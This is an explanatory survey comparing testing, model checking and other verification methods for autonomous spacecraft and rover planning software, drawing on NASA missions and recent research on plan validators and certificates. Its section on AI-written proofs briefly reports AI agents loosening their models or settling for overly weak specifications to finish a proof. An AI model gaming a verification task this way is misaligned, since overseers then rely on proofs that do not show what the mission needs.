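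The team found an error immediately, then spent hours working out that the sequence of events in the counterexample was impossible, although the underlying bug was real. The team then wrote a more realistic clock, which started at 0 and at each reading either stayed the same or moved forward, up to a maximum. This clock ruled out impossible sequences, but it could also rule out real ones and cause the team to miss a bug. Brat and colleagues considered this risk acceptable because the team still found almost all the known errors.

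The experimenters had also supplied a "universal planner", which generates every possible plan up to a certain size. The team preferred to try a few specific plans and adjust the search settings, and used the universal planner only when they ran out of ideas. This may be why the team found few plan errors early on, and perhaps also why they found so few of the unknown bugs. A mistake in the universal planner hid one of the planted errors until the last version.

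The testers intended to try malformed plans, such as one with an end time before its start time. They missed the two planted bugs that needed a malformed plan because they did not work through the combinations systematically. Their search for deadlocks was more inventive. They ran the program on two operating systems and two versions of Java, and for the last version they changed thread priorities and inserted pauses. Those changes exposed two previously unknown deadlocks, so the testers might have found more if they had made the changes earlier.

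The runtime-analysis team made less use of DBRover than the experimenters had asked, because it needs formulas for each plan. For the plan with two drives, one of them would be

always (drive 1 ends → eventually, within 10 seconds, drive 2 starts)

The team called writing these formulas a "consistent overhead". For small plans, reading the program's output was easier, although DBRover caught some errors that the team had missed by reading. The team's success with plan errors is therefore little evidence of how well DBRover works. The team mostly used the same technique as the testers, but one member also studied the code until they understood it about as well as the developer did.

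The static-analysis team used PolySpace, which marks each risky operation as certain to fail, safe, unreachable or undecided. Long runs took about eight hours, and one took 23. The team's computers did not have enough memory for PolySpace's most precise setting, and the team struggled with an overwhelming number of undecided operations. The team overlooked some obvious faults and reported many that were not real. But by reading the code closely, it also found four logic errors of a kind that PolySpace can't detect.

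### How much weight the results can bear

Each method had only one team, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the two people using it. If the colleague who learned the code so thoroughly had joined the testers, testing might have done best on plan errors. Brat and colleagues say that statistically valid conclusions are impossible, and estimate that the experiment took at least a person-year, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

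The experimenters assigned people to the methods they knew best. Both people who used model checking were doctoral students in the field, and one had helped develop Java PathFinder. The results therefore show what each method can do when experts use it, and an ordinary engineer might have spent much longer on that impossible counterexample. Several of the experimenters had also built the tools under test.

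The hours leave out some of the work that the formal methods required. Before the clock started, the experimenters translated the code, wrote the first time simplification and built the universal planner, all of which a real project would have to do itself. However, mistakes in these preparations also took up some of the model-checking team's time.

The planted bugs should have favoured testing, because the developers had already found each of them, probably by ordinary means. Testing still did worst on deadlocks and races. That result is fairly convincing despite the small numbers, because a test runs the threads in only one order, while the other two methods account for many. The ranking on plan errors has no such explanation and could easily change with different people.

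### Checking the executive against its plans

The Ames group then built a testing framework that made up for two of the weaknesses it had seen. The framework uses a model checker to generate every plan structure up to a certain size, including the odd ones that testers forget, and it generates temporal formulas for each plan. A monitor checks whether the real executive's behavior satisfies those formulas.

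In *Experiment on Verification of a Planetary Rover Controller*, Akhavan, Bensalem and colleagues at VERIMAG, a French research laboratory, tried to cover every run of K9's executive on a given plan. They wrote a program to turn a plan into an observer automaton that recognises incorrect runs. For the plan with two drives, the observer would start a clock when the first drive ended and move to an error state if more than 10 seconds passed before the second started. They then modelled the executive by hand and searched all its runs alongside the observer.

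| Plan | Tasks and blocks | States in the plan's model | States in the executive's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 127 | 323 |
| B | 3 | 196 | 771 |
| C | 6 | 164,391 | 3,269 |
| D | 6 | 1,617 | 4,172 |

Plans C and D are the same size, but C's model has about 100 times as many states, so a plan's size is a poor guide to how hard the plan is to check.

Akhavan and colleagues found no violations. Given how many bugs the Ames teams had found, this is weak evidence that the executive was correct. Their model left out the database and the component that checks conditions, on the assumption that both worked. Akhavan and colleagues may also have had a version of the executive without some of the bugs, and they acknowledge that a model made by hand may not match the code.

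One suggested alternative is conformance testing, in which testers run the real executive and give a record of each run to the same observer. This covers only the runs they try, but it avoids modeling the executive, which was the hardest part of the work.

### Testing and verifying learned policies

Most recent comparisons involve policies trained by machine learning, often neural networks. An engineer can't find a mistake in a neural network by reading its weights, so the realistic options are to run it many times or to prove properties of it.

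When a test run fails, the tester has to work out which decision caused the failure. For example, a truck on a line of squares must not drive past the end. At each step it raises or lowers its speed by 1 and then moves that many squares. It has 3 squares left and a speed of 2. If it brakes, it moves 1 square and can stop at the next step. If it accelerates, it moves 3 squares and will then go 2 squares past the end even if it brakes. The failure happens on the last move, but the decision to accelerate one step earlier caused it.

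Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, make this idea precise. A state is safe if some policy could avoid failure from there, however chance events turn out. A fault is a decision that can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. Their program runs a policy many times, steering chance events towards failure, and then works backwards along each unsafe run to find the fault.

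The experiments tested neural networks on 13 benchmark problems, with 1,000 attempts for each search setting. Steering found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random, although no setting found any in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks. The program's best algorithm evaluated most states in a fraction of a second and identified at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs.

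Each of those judgments is a small proof that a safe policy exists or that none does. The algorithm's speed also depends on the problem. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) constructed problems with d layers that have 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths, and proved that the algorithm must follow every path. With 40 layers, there are 82 states and over a trillion paths. Their own algorithm avoids this exponential growth and is about as fast on the original benchmarks.

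Verifying a whole policy is much harder. In many networks, each neuron passes its input on if it is positive and otherwise outputs 0, so two layers of 64 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of these two cases. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, reduce the work by grouping states by the answers to a few yes/no questions, such as whether more than three blocks are on the table. Their tool finds which groups the policy can move between. If a route to failure exists between groups but not between actual states, the tool adds a question that splits a group and tries again.

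The tool calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure from the worst starting state. On a problem with four blocks, it took 18 seconds for a network with 16 neurons per layer, 33 seconds for one with 32, and just over two hours for one with 64. It finished 16 of 32 cases within its limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, and the slowest of these took 10.6 hours. In ten of the 16, the probability of failure was at least 95%. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers finished only one case.

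| | Testing (Jain and colleagues) | Verification (Vinzent and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer | 16 to 256 | 16 to 64 |
| Time limit | 30 minutes per state | 12 hours per case |
| Result | Specific faulty decisions | Bounds on the probability of failure |
| Success | A fault in 86% of unsafe runs | 16 of 32 cases finished |

These two studies do not cover the same problems. For example, Vinzent and colleagues changed Blocksworld so that chance events could make it unsafe, so the failures that verification found there do not show that testing missed them.

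*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tests and verifies the same policies. Each policy is a set of decision trees that score every action, and the policy picks the action with the highest total. The paper's program tests a policy for faults, adjusts the scores as little as possible to change the faulty decisions, and repeats. When testing finds no new faults, the program can try to prove that the policy is safe.

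On almost all of the 13 benchmarks, this process made the policies substantially safer without making them worse at reaching their goals. Verification often ran out of time, but it proved some of the final policies safe and, in one benchmark, found unsafe runs that testing had missed. Cascioli and colleagues still regard testing as much more practical for finding unsafe behaviour, and their results support verifying a policy after testing stops finding any.

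Work on continuous control has produced similar results. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compared four attack algorithms, which look for inputs that make a neural network fail, with three network-verification tools on the same tasks. Neither group was clearly better at finding failures. This comparison favors testing, however, because it leaves out the ability to show that no failures exist, which only verification tools have.

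*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) argues that sampling is inefficient at finding rare but critical failures. In one experiment, a learned safety filter for a simulated vehicle kept 46.4% of 1,000 runs safe, partly because training had enforced the safety conditions only at sampled states. Testing would expose such a common failure almost immediately, so this experiment is not evidence about rare failures.

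### Which method suits which fault

The best method depends on the kind of fault. The table combines the results above with those from Remote Agent and Livingstone:

| Type of fault | Method to try first | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads take locks in conflicting orders | Runtime analysis | JPaX found all such deadlocks planted in K9 | Some run must use the locks |
| A thread misses a signal | Model checking | It alone found K9's deadlock 2, and it found similar errors in Remote Agent | Someone must simplify the program |
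| Data race | Runtime analysis | JPaX found K9's race in every version | Some run must use the variable |
| Variable without a value, or array overrun | Static analysis | PolySpace checks all the code for such faults | Many false alarms |
| Executive mishandles an unusual plan | Generated plans with a monitor | K9's testers missed both bugs that needed malformed plans | Someone must define correct behaviour exactly |
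| Planner runs out of time | Scenario testing | It exposed dozens of such bugs in Remote Agent's planner | A change of mission profile can undo the results |
| Contradiction in a domain model | Model checking | It found bugs in Livingstone's models that testing had missed | It can't compare the model with the machine |
| Unsafe decision by a learned policy | Steered testing, then verification | Verification found unsafe runs that testing had missed | Verification often runs out of time |

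The evidence on how the methods compare is strongest for faults that depend on thread timing, where the K9 experiment, the Remote Agent studies and the theory agree, and weakest for errors in carrying out plans, where one method did better on the planted bugs in K9 and another on the unknown ones.

The methods also differ in how much they help a programmer fix a fault. K9's testers could usually report only that a plan had gone wrong and spent little time finding out why, so the experimenters often had to guess which bug was responsible. A monitor records part of what led to the failure. A model checker returns every step that led to it, but if the checker ran on a simplified version of the program, those steps may be impossible in the real one.

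## Which methods do space missions use, and why?

Space missions still rely mostly on tests and on people reading code, although model checking did better than testing at finding the bugs planted in K9. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, reviewed the major autonomous systems that NASA had flown or was about to fly. In every case, most of the effort went into testing and what he calls informal methods, such as design reviews, code walkthroughs and safety analyses. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods used were static analysers.

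| System | What the software does | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Observing One, a satellite | Plans observations on board; over 100,000 lines of code | Several static analysers; automatic generation of the executive's checks |
| IPEX, a very small satellite | Plans and processes images on board | Static analysers |
| Curiosity, a Mars rover | All flight software, not only the autonomous parts | SPIN on critical multithreaded code; automatic generation of code from state diagrams; four static analysers |
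| Perseverance's onboard planner | Schedules most of the rover's activities; about 56,000 lines | Static analysers |

IPEX was the easiest to test. It did not control its own orientation, and its processor ran Linux, so tests on an ordinary workstation closely resembled flight.

Chien counts static analysis as a formal method, although it can't tell whether a plan will drain the battery. This makes formal methods look more common than they are. Curiosity is the only mission in the table that used a model checker, and its team used it to look for thread errors rather than to check a planner.

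Chien worked on several of these systems himself, and all of them are NASA's. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, surveyed developers in several industries, with space the largest group. Asked how they had verified autonomous components, the developers gave these answers most often:

- simulation-based testing, 20% of answers
- unit and integration testing, 19%
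- manual reviews of models or code, 18%

Automated model analysis came last, with 3%. Only 34 people answered this question, and each could choose several methods. If they chose three or four each, 3% is three or four answers. The survey ran from April to June 2019, so it doesn't capture any later changes in practice. Its results agree with Chien's review but add little evidence.

### Earth Observing One: one rule, four safeguards

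From 2003, software on Earth Observing One could analyze an image, detect something such as a volcanic eruption, and plan more images of the same place. A planner called CASPER passed activities to an executive, which sent commands to the satellite's ordinary flight software. NASA intended the experiment to last six months, but the software went on to run the mission until 2017.

Before the software took control, specialists in each part of the satellite listed the ways in which wrong commands could damage it. Chien puts the total at over 80. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards in four places and built every one that took a reasonable effort. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, give two examples:

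| Safeguard in | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument points at the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' procedures | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Plan "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Plan turns only for when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switch the instrument off if it has been on too long | Refuse to start a turn while the covers are open |
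| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the satellite into a safe state |

If four safeguards each fail to stop a dangerous command once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million times. But safeguards derived from the same source can contain the same mistake. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, describes a program that translated constraints from the planner's domain model into checks for the executive. In the paper's example, an instrument's cover must be open during calibration according to the text, but the model and the executive's check both require it to be closed. This may only be a slip in the paper, but on a real satellite the executive's check would not have caught the planner's mistake.

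The satellite was already in orbit when the team built the domain model, so they could check it against past operations. They gave CASPER past requests and compared its commands with those the operators had sent. A difference in the order of two commands could mean that the model lacked a constraint. The team also compared predicted telemetry with the real records and corrected the model until the two were consistent.

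Tran and colleagues report that modelling errors were the most common cause of anomalies in flight. In July 2004 the executive blocked a scheduled transmission to Earth. Its model required the transmitter's current and voltage to be at the right level before the transmitter could be switched on, but on the real satellite they reached that level only afterwards. The tests had passed because the testbed had no transmitter and its simulated readings were always at the "on" level. The executive also blocked the deletion of the stored images because the transmission had not succeeded, and operators then sent the data manually.

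Tran and colleagues describe three other anomalies:

- A bug in the flight software's timekeeping made a successful image-processing step look like a failure, so the software cancelled the steps that depended on it.
- Operators switched the transmitter on by hand for an unscheduled contact. This conflicted with the planner's model, and the planner deleted the next scheduled contact.
- A busy processor delayed the news that a cover had closed, so the executive sent the "close" command again.

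In three of the four cases the software did too little, and in the other it repeated a harmless command. A cautious design should fail in these ways, although a missed contact can still mean losing data.

Chien describes most of the satellite's anomalies as systems-engineering problems, not coding errors such as bad pointers. Static analysis, the mission's main formal method, therefore could not have caught most of the anomalies. A model checker could have found that the transmitter could never switch on, but only if its model had specified that the readings depend on the transmitter. The people who built the simulator had assumed that they did not.

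### Perseverance's planner

Operators of earlier Mars rovers gave every activity a fixed start time and a generous margin, so the rovers often sat idle. Perseverance's planner instead reschedules activities when one finishes early, runs late or fails. It also schedules the rover's sleep and motor heating.

The planner takes activities in order of priority, puts each one in a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never moves it afterward. It can miss a better schedule, but it avoids the long backtracking that made Remote Agent's planner run out of time. Limiting computation matters because the planner runs on a 133 MHz computer that has many other tasks.

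Verification also influenced the design. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a written analysis of how the planner's running time grows with the number of activities. Partly because of this analysis, the team had the planner look up heating times in a table instead of searching for them. The lookup takes constant time and always finishes. The team then argued that the whole planner terminates because every part of it has a bounded number of steps. Chien classes this as an informal method. The team also rejected a feature that would have made rescheduling more efficient, because the gain did not justify the extra code and verification.

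Chien's 2022 review mentions scenario tests based on about a year of the rover's operations. By the time the full campaign ended, scenario testing had become the secondary method. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) explains that scenario testing had been the main approach for Earth Observing One and IPEX but was not enough for a more complex vehicle in a less predictable environment. Most tests therefore targeted one capability at a time, such as heating or recovery from a failed activity.

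*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes a typical test. Activity C requires A to succeed and B to finish, while D requires only that C has finished or is not on the schedule. When the tester makes A fail, C should disappear from the schedule and D should still run, so that one failure does not stop everything after it. The planner behaved as expected.

For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 154 requirements and say the team found and resolved 57 anomalies. Reich and Chien's later totals are 182 test cases, 139 requirements and 59 problem reports, so the two papers probably use different counting methods.

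The team dropped its planned Monte Carlo tests, which would have run the planner under many randomly chosen conditions, because it could adapt hundreds of real plans instead. That was reasonable, but those plans came from the old way of operating. The planner moves activities to new times, when the rover may be colder or have less power, so past operations are not a random sample of the conditions it will run under. The team also tried the planner on a near-identical rover on Earth and in three short trials on Mars before relying on it.

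The planner took over on 5 October 2023. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, it had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, and no anomaly had forced the operators back to the old method. They went back to it only for a planned period when the Sun lay between Earth and Mars. If the plans were independent and typical of future ones, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.8% per plan on the chance of a forced return. Reich and Chien counted six smaller anomalies in flight by early 2025.

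### Newer systems and European guidance

In some newer uses of AI, engineers check the output because they can't verify the program that produced it. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, for which Anthropic's Claude models chose the route using images and terrain data. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. These checks gave evidence only about those two drives.

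Other new software checks its results by repetition. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds Perseverance's position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The program runs on a commercial processor with at least 46 unreliable memory bits, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed a memory check and the next two agreed, so the rover accepted the result. Repetition, like Ariane 5's backup unit, does not protect against a mistake in the program itself.

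European guidance gives simulation a large role. *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*, by Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, summarises a technical memorandum from ECSS, the European space standards body. The memorandum covers space systems in general and sets out the types of simulator engineers should use to check requirements and designs in the early phases of a mission.

Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023), from a study for the European Space Agency, deals with autonomy more directly. It presents the results of an FBK project in which a model checker generates test scenarios from a model and a monitor checks the result of each simulation against formal properties. The team tested this on a simulated Mars rover with two machine-learning components, one that estimated how much time and power activities would need and one that looked for unusual objects in images.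 The trial showed that the method was feasible. Solenix recommended further work, so the method is still a proposal and not yet a requirement for missions.

### The case against relying on tests

Chien's review describes a practice that he doesn't think can last. Besides the fact that tests can't prove the absence of bugs, the number of cases explodes as autonomous systems become more complex. Reviews depend on experts, whose time is expensive. He supports this with figures for residual defects, the defects that remain in software after release. The last column below applies each rate to a program the size of Perseverance's planner:

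| Software | Residual defects per 1,000 lines | In 56,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle avionics | 0.1 | 6 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | 11 |
| Broad survey of software | 1.4 | 78 |
| Survey of military systems | 5 to 55 | 280 to 3,080 |

These figures are old. Chien took them from earlier publications, and the shuttle last flew in 2011. They also describe software that had been through all of its developers' checks, so we can't use them to separate the effect of testing from that of reviews or analysis. To show that formal methods do better, we would need the same figures for comparable software with formal proofs.

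The shuttle's very low rate can even serve as an argument for conventional methods. Perseverance's six anomalies in about 56,000 lines give a similar rate, roughly 0.1 per 1,000 lines. But the number of anomalies may differ from the number of defects, because operator mistakes can also cause anomalies and some defects may not have caused any yet.

So the figures only weakly support Chien's argument, though the growing number of cases is a problem whatever the defect rate. He remains optimistic about formal methods and names four problems that have kept missions from using them more.

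### Specification and representation

To prove that a planner returns valid plans, an engineer needs exact descriptions of the domain model, the planner's algorithm and what "valid" means. The domain model already exists, but Chien objects that the other two descriptions take tremendous effort to write, are needed mainly for the proof, and may be wrong.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that people expect an autonomous system to act reasonably, which is very hard to turn into requirements. Even a precise requirement may be unusable as it stands. Their example is fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take about 3 million hours without an accident, or some 340 years for one vehicle. Engineers must instead work out what the requirement implies for each sensor,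 planner and controller, and then verify that they have done so correctly.

A rule in Perseverance's planner shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The rule covers conditions such as "activity B may start only if activity X is not scheduled". Parjan and Gaines explain that if X does not exist in the current plan or the last two, the software must treat this condition as false, even though X is not scheduled. Perhaps this is because a missing activity suggests a mistake in the plan. If an engineer wrote the condition as ¬scheduled(X), it would be true in this case.

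Testers need specifications too. Someone has to decide what should happen to B before a test of it can pass or fail, and Perseverance's team wrote more than 100 requirements for this purpose. Some properties also require no knowledge of the mission, so a tool can look for deadlocks, or for Livingstone's inconsistent guards, without a new specification. But a proof needs a statement that is right for every case, while a tester can judge one case at a time.

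Spacecraft are difficult to represent because they combine geometry, continuous quantities such as energy, and several scales of time. On Perseverance, a motor's warm-up time depends on the time of day, and two activities scheduled close together can share the heat. None of the machine-checked planners from 2020 to 2026 could represent this directly.

However, flight software often simplifies the world already. Perseverance's planner treats temperatures as constant within each 10-minute interval, which gives about 148 intervals per Martian day. A verification model could use the same intervals and still describe the planner's heating calculations exactly. Measurements on Mars can separately test whether real temperatures stay close enough to constant for 10 minutes. Chien notes that practical problems are usually bounded and don't need the most general kinds of logic.

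### Tractability and expertise

Perseverance's planner ran about 16 times per Martian day on average. If each run had only two possible outcomes, one day would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible histories, and a three-day plan would have about 280 trillion. Chien suggests searching some of these histories for violations. This can find errors faster than ordinary testing, but an incomplete search that finds no errors does not prove that there are none.

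Chrszon and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center wrote a program that translates a satellite design into the languages of several model checkers. The design consists of state machines, each describing the modes of one component, and rules about which modes can occur together. They enlarged the design by copying components until it had 254 state machines and 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states. When the components sent no messages to each other, NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, took about 50 seconds to search the whole design for deadlocks.

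The search became much harder when components left messages in a buffer for others to read later. The best tool could handle 37 state machines when each buffer had room for one message, but only 26 when each had room for three. Early satellite designs are often small enough to check this way, as Chrszon and colleagues point out. But delayed signals caused Remote Agent's deadlock, so missions may most need the method for designs with buffered messages, where it is weakest.

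Chien notes that world-class specialists performed Curiosity's SPIN analysis, and few missions can hire such people. Chrszon and colleagues' translation needs no manual simplification, so an engineer can use it without knowing how a model checker works. While building their example, they found several real design errors, including some in which a component waited for a message that a rule prevented another component from sending. They are specialists themselves, however, so this doesn't show how well ordinary engineers would do.

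### When an AI system writes the proof

AI systems have reduced the need for expertise far more than Chien could have expected in 2022. In 2026, they wrote LeanPlan's heuristics, with machine-checked proofs, and Specula's properties and verification models. None of this was flight software, but a mission that can't hire a proof specialist can now use an AI system instead.

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI system that wrote it. But the proof assistant can't check whether the theorem matches what the mission needs. Suppose an AI system translates Perseverance's rule as ¬scheduled(X), writes a program to match, and proves that the program obeys the formula. The proof is correct, but B still starts in a case where the mission forbids it. The proof is worthless as evidence that the rover follows the mission's rule, and it may do harm if the team skips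 a test because of it.

A specification can also be too weak. For example, a planner that never returns a plan still satisfies a specification that requires only soundness. An AI system whose only goal is to finish a proof might well settle for a specification this weak, much as Specula's agents sometimes loosened their models.

Reading a specification takes much less time than reading a long proof, but readers overlook mistakes. A better check is to test the specification on cases with known answers. Perseverance's testers ran a case in which B depended on an activity X that did not exist, and expected the condition to be false. The formula ¬scheduled(X) is true in that case, so this test would expose the mistake before anyone attempted a proof.

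## Can checking each plan replace verifying the planner?

A proof about a planner covers every plan it could return, but a mission carries out only the plans it receives. Engineers could therefore leave the planner unverified and use a program called a plan validator to check each plan before the executive starts it. A validator can be much simpler than a planner, because checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one.

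Suppose a rover can choose among 10 actions at every step and needs a plan of 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a program that tried a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Planners avoid most of this work by using heuristics and recording the states they have already reached, but in the worst case the search still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A validator checks only one sequence, which takes about 100 small operations if each action has five preconditions and effects in total.

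For a plan made of simple actions, one pass is enough:

1. Set the current state to the starting state.
2. Take the next action. If any of its preconditions is false in the current state, reject the plan and report the action.
3. Otherwise, apply the action's effects to get the new current state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no actions are left. Accept the plan if the goal holds, and reject it if not.

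Here is the algorithm at work on a valid plan for the toy rover:

| Action | State before | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm up camera | at lander, camera cold, battery 10 | camera cold; battery at least 3 | allowed |
| Drive to the rock | at lander, camera warm, battery 9 | at lander; battery at least 6 | allowed |
| Take picture | at rock, camera warm, battery 5 | at rock; camera warm; battery at least 5 | allowed |
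| (end of plan) | at rock, picture taken, battery 2 | goal: picture taken | plan accepted |

The validator rejects the plan "drive to the rock, take picture, warm up camera" at its second action. The drive is allowed and leaves 6 units, but the camera is still cold when the picture is due. This result doesn't depend on how the planner came up with the plan or whether the planner has bugs.

### Bugs in validators

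VAL is the validator that most planning competitions use. It reads planning problems written in PDDL, the standard language for describing them. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL crashed on 111 competition problems. It also accepted some incorrect plans and rejected some correct ones on problems they constructed themselves.

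In one of the wrong acceptances, an action required P to hold for the objects OA and OB, and VAL treated this as satisfied when P held for O and AOB instead. Both facts spell "POAOB" when run together, which may have caused the error. The competition problems had not exposed this bug, presumably because none of them used object names that collide.

Abdulaziz and Lammich then built a validator with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Somebody still has to read the definition of "valid", but it is only 50 lines long, whereas the corresponding code in VAL is 224. The verified validator is also fast, taking at most 0.12 seconds on each of 70 plans from a competition's rover problems, compared with at most 0.09 for VAL.

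Plans whose actions have durations need a more complicated check, because the actions can overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) splits each action into a start, an end, and a condition that must hold in between. Its validator sorts the starts and ends by time. At each time, it checks the preconditions of whatever is starting or ending, the conditions of every action still running, and whether simultaneous changes interfere with each other.

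For example, suppose the camera finishes warming up at minute 35 and the picture starts at exactly minute 35. One action makes the camera warm at the same instant that another needs it warm, so the validator rejects the plan. A start at minute 35.01 is acceptable, but VAL requires the user to set a minimum gap between such events, and with a gap of 0.1 it would reject this plan too. Abdulaziz and Koller proved that no fixed gap is necessary if the validator uses exact fractions. In their tests, their validator always agreed with VAL. It was slower but never took more than a second.

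Neither verified validator supports preconditions about quantities, so neither could handle the toy rover's battery thresholds directly. Both also rely on an unverified parser to read the problem from a file. If the parser misread a precondition, the validator would correctly check the plan against the wrong problem.

### Confirming that no plan exists

When a planner reports that a problem has no plan, a validator has nothing to check. Such reports can be wrong, as Madagascar's were when it missed plans of the length it was looking for. A wrong report could make a spacecraft give up a goal it could have achieved.

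A planner can support its claim with a certificate, a piece of evidence that a small program can check. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, use a set of states with three properties:

- it contains the starting state
- it contains no goal state
- no action leads out of it

If a set of states contains the initial state but no goal state, and no action leads out of the set, then no sequence of actions can reach the goal. Every problem without a plan has such a set, because the set of all reachable states meets these conditions.

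Suppose the toy rover must take the picture and also return to the lander. This is impossible with 10 units of battery, and a certificate can consist of just three groups of states:

| Group of states | After a drive | After warming up the camera | After a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: at lander, no picture, battery at most 10 | group B | group A | not allowed |
| B: at rock, no picture, battery at most 6 | group A | group B | group C |
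| C: at rock, picture taken, battery at most 3 | not allowed | group C | not allowed |

The rover starts in group A. No group has the rover at the lander with the picture taken, and every allowed action leads to one of the three groups, so there is no plan. The certificate would stay this short even if the rover had twenty heater switches that affected nothing else. The switches would increase the number of reachable states to about 6.3 million, but the groups wouldn't need to mention the heaters.

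Certificates are not always so compact. In the worst case they are exponentially long, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same. Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to an existing planner and tried two heuristics:

| | First heuristic | Second heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the planner found to be unsolvable | 212 | 223 |
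| Certificates it produced within 30 minutes | 136 | 191 |
| Certificates the checker confirmed within four hours | 123 | 155 |

The checker found no wrong certificates, but it left 30% to 42% of the planner's claims unconfirmed. An onboard computer with little time or memory would probably confirm fewer.

Certification is even harder when actions have durations. The system in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* translates a problem into automata with clocks, runs an ordinary model checker, and checks the result with a verified program. It proved 75 of 397 test problems unsolvable, while the best unverified tool proved 146. Most of the other attempts ran out of time or memory.

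Certificates can also show that a plan is optimal. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), a validator such as VAL confirms that the plan is valid and calculates its cost, then a separate program checks a proof that no plan has a lower cost.

Certificate checkers have bugs too. In *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, Nicodemus (2026) reports finding a serious one in Helve, an unverified checker. Helve was supposed to test whether one set of actions was a subset of another, but a wrong variable name made it compare the second set with itself, so the test always passed. In principle, someone could exploit this to make Helve accept a false proof that a solvable problem has no plan. Nicodemus was writing a verified replacement, but it could not yet check real certificates.

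Logic solvers, which some planners use internally, have the same problem. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports faults in five solvers and three proof checkers. He had AI agents write new checkers and prove them correct, but the proofs initially covered each checker's decision and not the code that printed it. When he deliberately swapped the two exits of one checker, the program still passed verification, although it now printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit.

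### What a valid plan leaves open

Even a perfect validator checks a plan only against the domain model. Suppose that of 1,000 plans from an unverified planner, 20 violate the model and 5 others satisfy it but would fail on the spacecraft because the model is wrong. The validator rejects the 20 but accepts the 5, so the share of bad plans falls from 2.5% of all plans to about 0.5% of accepted ones. Only a better model, or requirements written independently of it, can catch the remaining five.

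The 20 rejections also leave the mission without 20 plans it needed. A validator can't repair a plan or supply one that the planner failed to find. When a planner runs out of time, as Remote Agent's sometimes did, there is no plan to validate and usually no proof that a valid plan doesn't exist.

A validator also checks the plan using the durations and outcomes that the model predicts. Since validation is quick, the executive could repeat it whenever something unexpected happens. For example, when the toy rover started its drive 7 minutes late, a second check would have shown that it was going to miss its picture, early enough to switch to the plan that warms up the camera during the drive.

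Repeating the check helps only if a good alternative still exists. If the ground is soft and the drive takes 35 minutes, the executive may not find out until it is too late to start the warm-up. Checking in advance whether the plan is controllable covers such cases, but it requires searching through the possible outcomes rather than making one pass through the plan.

### Blocking a command in flight

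A runtime monitor can check each command just before the executive sends it, using current sensor readings. On Earth Observing One, a program generated many of the executive's checks from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources. Chien suggests that this could count as a form of runtime validation. Such checks can stop a command that was valid when the planner chose it but no longer is. But because they come from the planner's descriptions of the satellite, they will not catch errors in those descriptions.

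A monitor can cause trouble by blocking commands. When Earth Observing One's executive wrongly blocked a transmission, the satellite was safe and its operators could send the data themselves. A spacecraft that is landing can't wait for its operators, so blocking a command could be as dangerous as carrying it out.

Some systems therefore pair the monitor with a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor blocks a command. This design, often called a Simplex architecture, lets engineers make the planner as complicated as they like, because only the monitor and the simple controller need proofs.

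The monitor has to step in while the trusted controller can still succeed. Suppose the toy rover is safe only at the lander, and its trusted controller can only drive home and wait there. Driving home takes 4 units and must leave 2, so the rover can be at the rock only with at least 6. The monitor must therefore predict the result of each command and block any that would leave the rover at the rock with less:

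| Command | Battery afterward, starting with 10 | Battery afterward, starting with 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the rock | 6 | 10 |
| Warm up camera | 5 (blocked) | 9 |
| Take picture | not reached | 6 |
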